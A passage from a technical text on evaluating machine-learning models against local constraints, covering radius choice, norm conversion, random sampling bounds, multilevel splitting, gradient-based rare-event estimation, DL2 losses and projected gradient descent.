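where h is the model, d is the distance, and X and X′ are two independent random inputs. If X′ lies within ε of X and gets a different output, X has a counterexample without any search. The bound is weak, because two random inputs are rarely close together. With 15 separate pairs of nearby records that get different outputs, among 1,000 records, a random pair is one of them with a probability of only 0.003%, so the bound is about 99.997%. Counting the records directly is more informative, since all 30 fail and at most 97% can be stable.

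Domain constraints don't limit the radius in this way. The loan rule requires the same thing of an input in every neighbourhood, so two applicants with opposite recorded decisions create no conflict. A model that refuses everybody satisfies the rule at every radius. The radius is limited only if the ball includes inputs that have no permitted output. For example, if income in the expense task could fall below zero, non-negative predictions could not add up to less than the income. For such a rule, the evaluator has to decide how far from a data point the neighbours are still plausible households, and can't determine this from the recorded labels.

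### When the true label changes inside the ball

A radius below the ceiling can still be too large, because the ceiling depends only on images in the data set, and a ball also contains many images that nobody has labelled. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues looked for neighbours of MNIST digits that people would read as a different digit.

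For each digit, the researchers' automatic method found the most similar training image of another class after small shifts and rotations, then used it to alter the digit within the permitted radius. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand. Forty people then classified the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them chose the same new digit. At a radius of 0.3, the automatic method succeeded for 21% of the digits and manual editing for 26%. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

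The conventional radius of 0.3 is therefore too large for at least a fifth of the digits tested, although it is below the limit of 0.369 set by class separation. The unaltered digits were much clearer, and all 40 people agreed on 98 of the 100.

A model can be proven robust and still misclassify images within the radius if the radius is too large. Tramèr and colleagues tested a model that was proven to give the correct class everywhere within a radius of 0.4 for 87% of the test images. On the automatically altered digits, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the model would still call some images a 3 after they had been changed into a 5.

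The same problem occurs with photographs, at a smaller scale. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a CIFAR-10 model that kept 73.71% accuracy under attack at 8/255. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 altered images that the model misclassified. From these answers, the team judged that 727 images no longer fitted their labels, because they showed no clear object or seemed to show the wrong one. Excluding these images raises the model's accuracy to 79.49%.

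If people classify all the remaining altered images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, so a perfect score may be the wrong target at this radius. The estimate comes from a few people who knew the project. But the attack was designed to fool the model, not to change what people see, so more images may have a neighbour that people would classify differently. Class separation again would not reveal such a problem, because the limit it gives for the radius on CIFAR-10 is more than three times 8/255.

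### A different radius for each data point

The distance at which the true label changes varies between images. Casadio and colleagues note that a small change to an ambiguous image, such as the blurred 7 described earlier, should ideally change its class. A single radius is therefore too large for the ambiguous images or needlessly small for the clear ones.

One solution is to limit each data point's radius to half its distance from the nearest data point with another label. For two points with different labels, each radius is then at most half the distance between them, so their balls can touch but not overlap. This removes conflicts between labels without removing any data points, but it shrinks the neighbourhoods where the classes are closest and a model is most likely to fail. CSat may then improve just because the test is easier there. An evaluator should publish the radii along with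 the result, or at least the share of data points with a reduced radius.

Tables can also need individual radii because a fixed radius allows proportionally larger changes to small values. In the earlier example, a radius of 0.1 allowed every household's income to change by up to 2,000 dollars, which is two-thirds of an income of 3,000 dollars but a ninth of an income of 18,000. Allowing each income to change by 10% of its own value would treat the two households more alike.

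Even a separate radius for each data point can't separate meaningful changes from meaningless ones of the same size. Tramèr and colleagues cite an experiment in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower-curtain print, whereas random noise of that size means nothing to a viewer. A radius that excludes the first change also excludes the noise. Tramèr and colleagues show that a distance that always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would solve the classification task, so nobody can expect to have such a distance before solving the task.

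### Converting a radius between norms

A radius chosen for one norm can't simply be reused for another. For a change v to n features, let ‖v‖∞ be its largest coordinate and ‖v‖₂ its Euclidean length. Then

‖v‖∞ ≤ ‖v‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖v‖∞

If only one feature changes, the Euclidean distance equals the largest change in any feature. If all d features change by the same amount, it is √d times that change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so this factor can be as large as about 55, and a largest change of 8/255 allows a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74.

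The inequalities transfer proofs between norms, but the transferred proof covers a much smaller region. A proof for all changes with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5 covers all changes of up to 0.5/55.4 per colour value, or about 2.3/255. Conversely, a proof at 8/255 per value covers a Euclidean radius of only 8/255, or 0.031. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) lists the standard test radii for CIFAR-10 as 8/255 for the largest change, 0.5 for Euclidean distance and 12 for the sum of changes. None of these three balls contains another, so a proof for one does not fully cover either of the others.

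A radius that looks moderate in one norm can allow a change, measured in another, that alters the correct label. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* found that its digit network still had quite good accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 4.5, but noted that changes of this size might confuse people too. Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. Since each pixel can change by at most 1, the Euclidean distance between the two images is at most √20, or about 4.47, which is within that radius.

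### Training at one radius and testing at another

Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs that a search has altered to raise its loss, also needs a radius. A model trained this way may fail just beyond that radius. The accuracy of the digit network trained at 0.3 dropped sharply at test radii slightly above 0.3, and Tramèr and colleagues describe such a model as having very little robustness at 0.4. An evaluator who tests only at the training radius will miss this.

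Training can make a network resist meaningful changes even beyond the training radius. Tramèr and colleagues found that a network trained at a radius of 0.2 was more likely than an ordinary network to keep its old answer when a digit had become a different one within a radius of 0.3 or more. Training at a larger radius made this worse. A larger training radius can therefore improve CSat while making the model less accurate by human judgement.

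The best training radius can differ widely from the one suggested by class separation. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), the best overall accuracy on two-dimensional data came from training at about twice the suggested radius, while on CIFAR-10 the best training radius was less than a fifth of the suggested one. A radius at which training fails isn't necessarily a limit on what a model can achieve. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) reports that ordinary adversarial training on MNIST stopped working above about 0.35, but attributes this to the initial weights and proposes better ones.

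Some evaluation methods also have to be trained at a radius. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* trains an estimator to find a distribution of input changes that is unfavourable to the model. For the same CIFAR-10 network at a test radius of 32/255, an estimator trained at 4/255 gave a robustness of 59.79%, and one trained at 16/255 gave 52.49%. Because the estimator's training radius can affect the result, the evaluator needs to report it along with the test radius.

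### Reporting a curve instead of a point

Plotting CSat against ε avoids having to choose a single radius. For the earlier model with four data points, whose nearest violations are 0.3, 0.05, 0.025 and 0 away, CSat is 75% up to a radius of 0.025, 50% up to 0.05, 25% up to 0.3 and zero beyond that. Readers concerned with measurement error can look at small radii, and those concerned with attacks can look at larger ones.

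*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends sorting the data points by the distance of the nearest counterexample found, which gives the whole curve at once. If a search works only at a fixed radius, the evaluator can find the distance for each data point by binary search, using six runs to locate a distance between 0 and 64/255 to within 1/255. Verifiers can produce a similar curve that is a lower bound. *DualApp* (2022) computes, for each input, the largest radius at which it can prove that the class stays the same.

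*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also advises extending the curve until accuracy reaches zero, which tests the search as well as the model. In the largest-change norm, a classifier for ten equally common classes can't have a true accuracy above 10% at a radius of 0.5, because every image can be changed into the same grey image within that radius. A higher measured accuracy means the search is missing counterexamples, probably at smaller radii too.

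Robustness can fall very steeply as the radius grows. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) tested a range of image encoders, networks that turn pictures into vectors, at radii of 1/255 or less. The table gives the median percentage of images that withstood each of two searches, one of 10 steps and one of 100, both run from five starting points.

| Radius | 10 steps | 100 steps |
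|---|---|---|
| 0.25/255 | 66.69 | 56.05 |
| 0.375/255 | 48.71 | 33.89 |
| 0.5/255 | 33.35 | 17.80 |
| 0.75/255 | 15.13 | 4.68 |
| 1/255 | 6.15 | 1.32 |

These encoders withstood most searches at one radius but almost none at four times that radius, which is still no more than an eighth of the conventional 8/255. At 8/255, nearly all of them would presumably score close to zero, so the evaluation would not show which were more robust. Comparing models may therefore require a smaller radius than deciding whether a model is safe against attack. The longer search also lowered the scores at every radius, so two curves are comparable only if the searches were equally strong.

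The ranking of models can also depend on the radius. Scionis and colleagues evaluated 20 robust models on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. When they varied the Euclidean radius, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. All 10 ImageNet models moved by at least two places when they varied the maximum-norm radius. In that norm, however, only one pair of models swapped places above the standard radius, so most of the reordering presumably happens at smaller radii.

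Scionis and colleagues rank models without choosing a radius by using the area under the curve. They divide it by the area for an imaginary model that does as well on each image as the best tested model for that image. The area under a CSat curve equals the average distance to the nearest violation. For the four data points, this is (0.3 + 0.05 + 0.025 + 0)/4, or about 0.094, and the first point contributes 80% of it. A model can therefore score highly because a few data points are far from any violation, even if others are very close to one.

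The area also depends on where the curve starts, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns against comparing areas between models with different accuracy on unaltered inputs. Using the area still involves a choice of radius, because it gives equal weight to all radii up to the one at which the imaginary model fails completely. Some of those radii may be so large that the true label changes inside the ball, and a model then scores higher for keeping its prediction where the label has changed. An evaluator who wants a single number from the curve should compute the area only up to the largest radius that the application can justify.

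## Random sampling of a neighbourhood

An evaluator can estimate how often a constraint fails around a data point by drawing neighbours at random, running the model on each and calculating the share that violate the constraint. The method uses only the model's outputs, so it works for neural networks, decision trees and models available only over the internet. Finding no violations is only weak evidence that none exist, because violations can be so rare that no practical number of draws would include one.

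### Drawing neighbours uniformly

Under a uniform distribution, any two parts of the neighbourhood with equal volume are equally likely to contain the draw. In the largest-change norm the ball is a cube, and each of the d features varies independently. With U₁, …, U_d drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a random neighbour is

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + ε(2Uᵢ − 1)

If a feature has its own limits lᵢ and uᵢ, the formula becomes x′ᵢ = lᵢ + (uᵢ − lᵢ)Uᵢ. This covers hyper-rectangles, and also pixels close to black or white, whose intervals stop at 0 or 1.

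In a Euclidean ball, a large change in one feature leaves less room for the others, so the features can't vary independently. The usual procedure draws a direction and a distance separately. A vector G of d independent standard normal numbers has no preferred direction, and dividing it by its length leaves only the direction:

x′ = x + ε · U^(1/d) · G/‖G‖

The exponent 1/d is needed because a ball has more volume near its surface than near its centre. A fraction (r/ε)^d of the volume lies within distance r of the data point, and setting this fraction equal to U gives r = ε · U^(1/d). For example, with two features, ε = 0.1, G = (1.2, −1.6) and U = 0.49, the direction is (0.6, −0.8) and the distance is 0.07, so the features change by 0.042 and −0.056. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, avoid drawing U separately. They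 draw d + 2 normal numbers and divide the first d by the Euclidean length of the vector of all d + 2.

For the sum norm, the evaluator draws d exponential random numbers Eᵢ, which a computer can produce as −ln Uᵢ, and d random signs Sᵢ:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + ε · U^(1/d) · Sᵢ · Eᵢ/(E₁ + … + E_d)

The fractions Eᵢ/(E₁ + … + E_d) divide the total change among the features, and every division is equally likely.

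With many features, nearly all the draws land close to the surface of the ball. For 784 pixels, a concentric ball with 99% of the radius has only 0.99⁷⁸⁴, or about 0.04%, of the volume in all three norms. A sample drawn at a radius of 0.1 therefore contains practically no neighbours within 0.05, and an evaluator who wants violation rates at several radii has to draw a new sample for each.

Clipping sets each impossible value to the nearest possible one, which distorts the distribution. In a cube, as described earlier, it leaves about half the black pixels black. In a Euclidean ball, it also moves the neighbours towards the centre. Suppose 600 of an image's 784 pixels are black and the others are mid-grey. A random draw lowers about 300 of the black pixels, and clipping cancels those changes. The other 484 pixels contribute about 484/784 of the original squared distance, so the clipped neighbours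 lie at about √(484/784), or 79%, of the radius. The sample therefore misses the outer fifth of the radius, where practically all the valid neighbours lie.

Reflection avoids this problem: if the draw lowers a black pixel, the evaluator raises it by the same amount. Because the ball is symmetrical, the resulting points are uniformly distributed over the valid part of the ball, as long as the evaluator redraws whenever a grey pixel leaves the valid range.

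A precondition can also distort the estimate, because the violation rate looks low when the precondition is false for many of the sampled neighbours. Flinkow and colleagues avoid this in *A General Framework* by sampling only from the region where the precondition holds.

### What a clean sample proves

If the local violation rate is v, the probability that n independent draws contain no violation is (1 − v)ⁿ. For v = 3/n this is about e⁻³, or just under 5%. If n draws contain no violation, an evaluator can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3/n. After 1,000 draws without a violation, the rate could still be 0.3%. An evaluator needs about three million such draws to show that the rate is below one in a million.

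The confidence applies to each data point separately. Among 10,000 data points that each have a violation rate of 0.3%, about 500 would show no violations in 1,000 draws by chance. For a bound that holds for all 10,000 at once with 95% confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes ln(10,000/0.05), or 12.2, so each data point needs about four times as many draws.

Measuring a rate takes more draws than bounding it. With n draws and a true rate v, the typical relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(nv), so reducing it to 10% takes about 100/v draws. For a rate of one in a million, that is about a hundred million runs of the model. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same rule for failures of engineered systems.

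No cleverer analysis of the same kind of sample can escape this cost. Birbil and Chi (2026), in *Local Violation Certification for Linear Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines*, consider someone who must decide whether a model has no violations or a violation rate of v, where v is at most 1/2. They prove that this person can't keep the probability of error at or below α in both cases with fewer than

ln(1/(2α)) / (2v)

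independent draws, for any α below 1/2. Their proof is short. A model without violations always produces a clean sample. A model with rate v produces one with probability

(1 − v)ⁿ ≥ e^(−nv/(1−v)) ≥ e^(−2nv)

The first step uses the inequality ln(1 − v) ≥ −v/(1 − v), and the second uses 1 − v ≥ 1/2. If n is below the bound, e^(−2nv) is greater than 2α, so taking a clean sample to mean "no violations" is wrong with a probability above 2α when the rate is v. Taking it to mean "rate v" is always wrong for the model without violations. Choosing between the two answers at random can't bring both errors down to α either.

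For a rate of one in a million and an error of 5%, the bound is ln(10)/(2 × 10⁻⁶), or about 1.15 million draws. By the 3/n rule, three million draws are enough, which is less than three times the bound. Birbil and Chi point out that looking at a single data point doesn't make the task easier, because the theorem holds for any distribution of inputs. Violations are also rarest around the data points where the model is most robust, and these are the points an evaluator would most like to certify.

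### Why random draws miss what a search finds

Consider again the earlier model that adds up 784 pixel values, with the constraint that the sum must stay below a limit. Every weight is 1. If every pixel may change by up to ε, the largest possible increase in the sum is 784ε. Under uniform random changes, each pixel's change has a mean of zero and a variance of ε²/3. The variances add up, so the standard deviation of the total is

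√(784/3) · ε ≈ 16ε

The worst change is therefore about 48 times the typical one. With d equal weights, the ratio is √(3d). The worst change grows in proportion to d, while the typical change grows only in proportion to √d because random changes largely cancel out.

Now suppose the data point has a margin of 392ε, half of the largest possible increase. A violation exists, since raising every pixel by slightly more than ε/2 produces one. The chance of drawing one at random has a simple upper bound, a case of Hoeffding's inequality. If δ is uniform between −ε and ε, the average of e^(sδ) is at most e^(s²ε²/2) for any s. The changes are independent, so the average of e^(s·total) is at most e^(784s²ε²/2). A non-negative quantity exceeds a level with a probability of at most its average divided by that level, which gives

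Pr[total ≥ t] ≤ e^(−st + 784s²ε²/2)

The right side is smallest when s = t/(784ε²), where it equals e^(−t²/(1568ε²)). For t = 392ε, this is e⁻⁹⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. Using the exact distribution of δ gives a bound below e⁻³²⁰. Random sampling will in practice never find this violation, but a search that follows the signs of the weights finds it immediately.

The gap between the worst change and a typical random one depends on how many pixels influence the score. For a linear score with weights w, the worst change is ε · Σ|wᵢ| and the standard deviation of a random change is ε · √(Σwᵢ²/3). If a single pixel has all the weight, the ratio between them is only √3, and random draws find violations easily. Neural networks aren't linear, but many behave similarly. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) cites theoretical and experimental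 work by Franceschi and colleagues, who found that a deliberately chosen change that causes an error is typically smaller than random noise that causes one, by a factor of about √d.

### Random draws and searches on the same networks

Casadio and colleagues found a constraint accuracy of 100% for standard robustness and above 98% for strong classification robustness. They called such figures deceivingly high and did not discuss these experiments further. For the smaller networks they trained in the ordinary way, the verifier proved standard robustness in the neighbourhoods of at most 0.5% of the images. The networks differ, so the two results don't measure the gap exactly, but they fit the calculation above.

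In *A General Framework*, Flinkow and colleagues made a more direct comparison by testing the same networks on random neighbours and on neighbours chosen by a search. They used the digit classifier described earlier, whose outputs had to stay within 0.05 of their original values, and the gliding drone's controller, a small network with six inputs. The table gives the percentage of neighbours that satisfied each constraint, for ordinary networks and those trained with a DL2 penalty.

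| Constraint | Ordinary, random | Ordinary, search | DL2, random | DL2, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: outputs stay within 0.05 | 85.64 | 0.49 | 98.08 | 92.38 |
| Drone 1: if far above the line, pitch down | 96.88 | 34.38 | 100.00 | 98.44 |
| Drone 2: if near the line at a suitable angle, output intermediate | 23.44 | 0.00 | 100.00 | 95.31 |
| Drone 3: if just above the line, fast and pitching down quickly, pitch up | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100.00 | 95.31 |
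| Drone 4: Lipschitz robustness near the line | 57.81 | 0.00 | 100.00 | 71.88 |

For the digits, training with the penalty raised the figure for random neighbours by 12 percentage points, but that for the search by 92. An evaluator who used only random draws would have judged the ordinary network fairly stable and the improvement modest.

The gap between random sampling and search can occur without hundreds of inputs, as it does for the first drone rule. The ordinary controller obeyed this rule at 96.88% of the random neighbours, but the search found violations for about two-thirds of the data points. Both figures would result if violations filled about 5% of the region around each affected point, because a single random draw per point would usually miss them and a good search would find them.

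All four controllers trained with DL2 scored 100% on random neighbours, although their scores under the search ranged from 71.88% to 98.44%. Random sampling therefore couldn't distinguish between them. The sample was probably also small. Every percentage for the drone is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests 64 data points. Drawing 64 random neighbours with no violations is compatible with an average violation rate of up to 4.6%.

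### Multilevel splitting

Webb and colleagues adapted a long-standing kind of statistical method to neural networks. The method, adaptive multilevel splitting, estimates the probability of rare events without waiting for them to happen. Few random neighbours violate a constraint, but some have smaller margins than others, and the method starts from those and works towards violations.

Suppose the data point in the pixel-sum example has a margin of 77ε instead of 392ε. A violation then requires a random increase of 4.75 standard deviations, which has a probability of about one in a million. The method replaces this single event with six steps. A tenth of the remaining neighbours pass each step, and multiplying the six fractions gives one in a million.

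| Step | Margin is at most | Share of all neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56ε | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 39ε | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 27ε | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 17ε | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 8ε | 1 in 100,000 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The evaluator doesn't need to know these thresholds in advance, because the procedure finds them as it goes:

1. Draw N neighbours from the stated distribution and compute their margins.
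2. Set the threshold so that the tenth of the neighbours with the smallest margins pass. If this threshold is below zero, use zero.
3. Multiply the running estimate, which starts at 1, by the share of neighbours that pass.
4. Discard the other neighbours and copy randomly chosen survivors until there are N again.
5. Move each copy many times at random, without letting its margin rise above the threshold.
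6. Return to step 2, and stop once the threshold has reached zero.

Without step 5, most of the N neighbours would be duplicates, and the next share would depend on a few survivors. The moves form a Markov chain, a sequence in which each position depends only on the one before. Webb and colleagues use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which proposes a random nearby point and then either moves there or stays put. If the distribution is uniform and the proposals are symmetrical, it accepts every point that lies inside the neighbourhood and meets the threshold. For other distributions, it also sometimes rejects a point that is less probable than the current one. After enough moves, the copies are spread over the permitted region like independent draws from it.

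The moves account for most of the computation. With the 10,000 neighbours and 1,000 moves per step that Webb and colleagues used, estimating a rate of 10⁻⁶ takes six steps and about 60 million runs of the model. If the moves worked perfectly, the relative error would be about 7%. Ordinary sampling needs about 190 million runs for that accuracy, only about three times as many. At a rate of 10⁻¹², splitting needs twelve steps and 120 million runs, whereas ordinary sampling would need about 10¹⁴ runs for the same accuracy. Each tenfold drop in the rate adds one step to splitting but multiplies the number of runs ordinary sampling needs for a given accuracy by ten.

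Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. A verifier had already shown that 172 of 500 constraints for this network had counterexamples and the other 328 had none. Ordinary sampling with 10 billion draws found no counterexamples for 8 of the 172, so the violation rates for those 8 are probably below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Splitting found a counterexample for all 172 and correctly returned zero for the other 328. It typically took about 3 seconds per constraint, compared with 3 minutes for ordinary sampling. The two methods' estimates agreed where violations were common enough for both to work, and they also agreed for an image classifier with about two million parameters.

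### How splitting fails

If the constraint has no violations, the threshold never reaches zero and the procedure would run forever, so Webb and colleagues stop it when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, and return zero. A result of zero means only that the method estimates a rate below this minimum. In one experiment with digits, the minimum was e⁻²⁵⁰. With that minimum, the method would return zero for the data point with a margin of 392ε, whose violation rate is below e⁻³²⁰, even though a violation lies only halfway to the edge of the neighbourhood.

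Splitting can greatly underestimate the violation rate when it uses too few moves per step. In 2023, Tit and colleagues tested it on a handwritten digit with a radius of 0.15, for which a long reference run had estimated a rate of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶. Splitting gave far lower values with few moves per step, and approached the reference only at about 500. For ResNet18, a photograph classifier with about 11 million parameters, it returned zero at every setting they tried, although the reference rate was about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. They used at most 512 neighbours for that network. Webb and colleagues' usual 10,000 might have given a better estimate, but would have needed much more computation.

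These errors are dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is. Even when an estimator is correct on average, most of its runs can be too low if a few give very high values. Repeating the run and comparing the results helps reveal this, as does increasing the number of moves until the estimate stops rising. Webb and colleagues found that larger images needed more moves. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025), a paper on engineering failures, also warns that too few samples per step can make the estimate substantially inaccurate.

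Repeated runs may still agree on a wrong answer if the violations lie in an isolated region. Suppose the margin falls gradually to a low but still positive value in one part of the neighbourhood, and drops sharply below zero in a small region elsewhere. The early steps keep the neighbours near the positive low point, and later moves can't cross the area of high margins between it and the violations.

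Splitting also needs a margin that shrinks as a violation gets closer, because a check that returns only "passed" or "failed" provides no intermediate steps. This is a problem for language models, where it is often unclear how close a harmless answer came to being harmful. *SCARCE* (2026) replaces the handwritten margin with one learned from data, and applies this to prompts that get around a language model's safety rules.

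### Replacing one neighbour at a time

The 2021 method of Tit and colleagues keeps a very small set of N neighbours, often only two. At each step it discards the neighbour with the largest margin and replaces it with a copy of another. It then moves the copy randomly a few dozen times, keeping its margin below that of the discarded neighbour. Each step multiplies the running estimate by 1 − 1/N.

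The rarer violations are, the more steps it usually takes until all N neighbours violate the constraint. If every replacement were an independent draw from the permitted region, the number of steps would follow a Poisson distribution with mean N · ln(1/v), where v is the violation rate. A data point passes if at least one neighbour still satisfies the constraint after a maximum number of steps. An evaluator can choose a critical rate and use the distribution to set this maximum so that a data point with a higher violation rate has at most a 1% chance of passing. With two neighbours and a critical rate of 10⁻¹⁰, the maximum is 64 steps, or about 2,600 runs of the model at 40 moves per step. Ordinary sampling would need 46 billion draws without a violation to give the same assurance.

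The guarantee assumes that the moves make each copy independent of the original, which is exactly true only after infinitely many moves. Tit and colleagues tested the method on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, checking five rules on each of 45 networks with a critical rate of 10⁻⁵⁰. A verifier found violations in 112 of these 225 cases. The method wrongly passed 9 of those 112, and the results were the same in all ten runs.

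Tit and colleagues' explanation is that the critical rate was not low enough, but this is hard to believe. In a five-dimensional box, a region with 10⁻⁵⁰ of the volume could be a cube whose sides are 10⁻¹⁰ of the box's, which is smaller than the rounding error of the numbers that most networks use. It seems more likely that both neighbours got stuck at a low point with a positive margin.

On handwritten digits with a radius of 0.1, the method passed 85% of the images at a critical rate of 10⁻³⁵, whereas a fast verifier proved only 22% free of violations. The other 63% that passed include images for which the verifier gave no conclusive result, and may include some with violations that random noise would almost never hit.

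### Moves that follow the gradient

Random moves are inefficient when there are many inputs, because most proposals lead away from the violations. The 2023 method by Tit and colleagues uses the gradient, which shows how the margin changes with each input. It gives each neighbour the weight e^(−βV), where V is the neighbour's margin, or zero if the neighbour violates the constraint. A strict threshold would be unsuitable for a gradient-based method because it treats all the neighbours below it alike. At β = 0 all the neighbours have the same weight. As β grows, the weights of neighbours that satisfy the constraint shrink towards zero, fastest where the margin is large, and the average weight approaches the violation rate.

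The method raises β in steps from β₀ = 0 to infinity, and the rate is a product of averages:

v = Πₖ average of e^(−(βₖ₊₁ − βₖ)V) over the neighbours at step k

Between steps, the sampler discards neighbours with large margins, copies others and moves them all. A Langevin move proposes shifting a neighbour a short distance towards smaller margins, with random noise added. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo combines several gradient steps into one proposal, which follows a path like that of a ball rolling over a landscape after a random push. Both methods then accept or reject the proposal so that the neighbours keep the right distribution.

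These moves are easiest to make with normally distributed numbers, so Tit and colleagues work with such numbers and convert them into neighbours. For a cube, the conversion is x′ᵢ = xᵢ + ε(2Φ(Gᵢ) − 1), where Gᵢ is a standard normal number and Φ(z) is the probability that such a number is below z. In the 2021 paper, this formula has a misprint, with the inverse of Φ in place of Φ.

For the digit with a rate of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, the gradient method needed about 10 moves per step, compared with about 500 for the earlier method. Computing a gradient takes more work than an ordinary run, but Tit and colleagues counted each gradient as two runs and still found that their method needed clearly less computation. The simpler Langevin moves did at least as well as the Hamiltonian ones. On a linear model with a known rate, the advantage over random moves was large at 10⁻¹² but small at 10⁻⁶, where it disappeared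 as the number of runs grew.

The method doesn't work on random forests or other models without a gradient, and it lacks the error guarantee of the 2021 version. The reference rates for the neural networks came from long runs of the same gradient method, so an error shared by all its runs would go unnoticed. According to Zhao, in 2025 there was still no benchmark for comparing such estimators.

### An exact rate for linear models

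If the model is linear and the noise is normally distributed, the evaluator can calculate the violation rate without drawing any neighbours. Suppose the score changes by a · δ when the input changes by δ, and δ has covariance matrix Σ. The change in the score is then normal, with standard deviation √(aᵀΣa). If the data point has margin m, the rate is

v = Φ(−m/√(aᵀΣa))

Birbil and Chi extend this to systems in which a linear model makes a forecast and an optimiser then chooses the cheapest plan that fits it. In their example, the forecast demand is 500 megawatts of electricity. The two cheapest generators run at full capacity, and a third, which can produce up to 260 megawatts, supplies the remaining 120. Emissions are 409 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the cap is 428.5, so the margin is 19.5 tonnes. As long as only the third generator responds to changes in demand, emissions are a linear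 function of the two features used in the forecast. Forecast errors give emissions a standard deviation of about 9.8 tonnes. The margin is therefore 2.0 standard deviations, and the probability of exceeding the cap is 2.3%.

In the same calculation, emissions that exceed the cap do so by 3.6 tonnes on average, almost always because the load was underestimated and rarely because of an error about renewable supply. An evaluator using random draws would need about 44 runs of the optimiser to find each violation.

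The formula holds only while the same generators are at their limits. Here, demand would have to change by at least 120 megawatts, or 6.8 standard deviations, before the third generator stopped or reached full capacity, so the error is negligible. If the third generator reached either limit before emissions reached the cap, the plan would follow a different linear rule and the formula could be badly wrong. The formula also fails if the forecasting model is a neural network, because normally distributed inputs then no longer produce normally distributed emissions.

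## Searching for a violation and proving there is none

A search looks for a violation by working out at each step which small change to the input brings the model closest to breaking the constraint. It can find rare violations that random draws would miss. If the search finds nothing, a violation may still exist, and only a proof that covers the whole neighbourhood can rule it out.

### From a formula to a number

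Like multilevel splitting, a search needs a number that changes gradually, not just a verdict of "holds" or "fails". In the DL2 system, Fischer and colleagues translate each constraint into a loss L that is zero when the constraint holds and positive when it fails:

| Constraint | Loss |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| a ≠ b | ξ if a = b, otherwise 0 |
| A and B | L(A) + L(B) |
| A or B | L(A) · L(B) |

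Here ξ is a positive constant. The other comparisons follow from these. For example, a = b means a ≤ b and b ≤ a, which gives the loss |a − b|. Similarly, a < b means a ≤ b and a ≠ b. Because DL2 has no rule for "not", it rewrites the formula until none is left, so "not (a ≤ b)" becomes b < a, and "not (A and B)" becomes "(not A) or (not B)".

Losses are never negative, so a sum is zero only if both parts are zero, while a product is zero if either part is. The loss of the whole formula is therefore zero exactly when the constraint holds.

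Suppose a model predicts expenses of 3,200 dollars for a household with an income of 3,000 dollars, including 180 dollars for going out. The total exceeds income by 200 dollars, and spending on going out exceeds its limit of 5% of income by 30 dollars, so the loss is 200 + 30 = 230. When constraints are joined by "or", the shortfalls are multiplied instead. For example, suppose a Beatles song must score at least 0 for pop or for rock, and the model gives it −2 and −0.5. The loss is 2 · 0.5 = 1, and raising either score to 0 makes the loss 0.

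The size of the loss depends on the units. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024) point out in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints* that DL2 uses absolute differences, so it treats 21,000 ≤ 20,000 as a thousand times worse than 21 ≤ 20, although both exceed the limit by 5%. If a formula combines a rule in dollars with a rule in percentages, the dollar amounts will dominate the sum unless the evaluator rescales them.

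### Projected gradient descent

The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which needs a model with a gradient. In the version below, PGD lowers the margin m, and distance is the largest change in any feature.

1. Start at the data point or at a random neighbour, z.
2. Compute the gradient of the margin at z.
3. Move every feature by a fixed step α in the direction that lowers the margin, which gives z − α · sign(∇m(z)).
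4. If a feature has left the neighbourhood, set it to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Check the constraint at the new input. If it fails, stop. Otherwise return to step 2, until the permitted number of steps runs out.
6. Start again from another random neighbour.

With Euclidean distance, the search moves along the gradient itself, and the projection moves any point outside the ball straight towards the data point until it reaches the ball's surface. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of size ε from the data point using only the signs of the gradient's components. One step is enough for a linear model, but other models need several smaller ones.

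A tiny network with two inputs shows the steps. Let relu(t) be t when t is positive and 0 otherwise. This function is the standard building block of neural networks, and the example uses two of them:

y = relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁)

The data point is (0, 0) and ε is 0.1, so both inputs lie between −0.1 and 0.1. The constraint is y ≤ 0.15. The search starts at the random neighbour (0.03, −0.01) and uses steps of 0.05.

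| Step | Before projection | After projection | y | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.03, −0.01) | (0.03, −0.01) | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 1 | (0.08, −0.06) | (0.08, −0.06) | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 2 | (0.13, −0.11) | (0.10, −0.10) | 0.20 | −0.05 |

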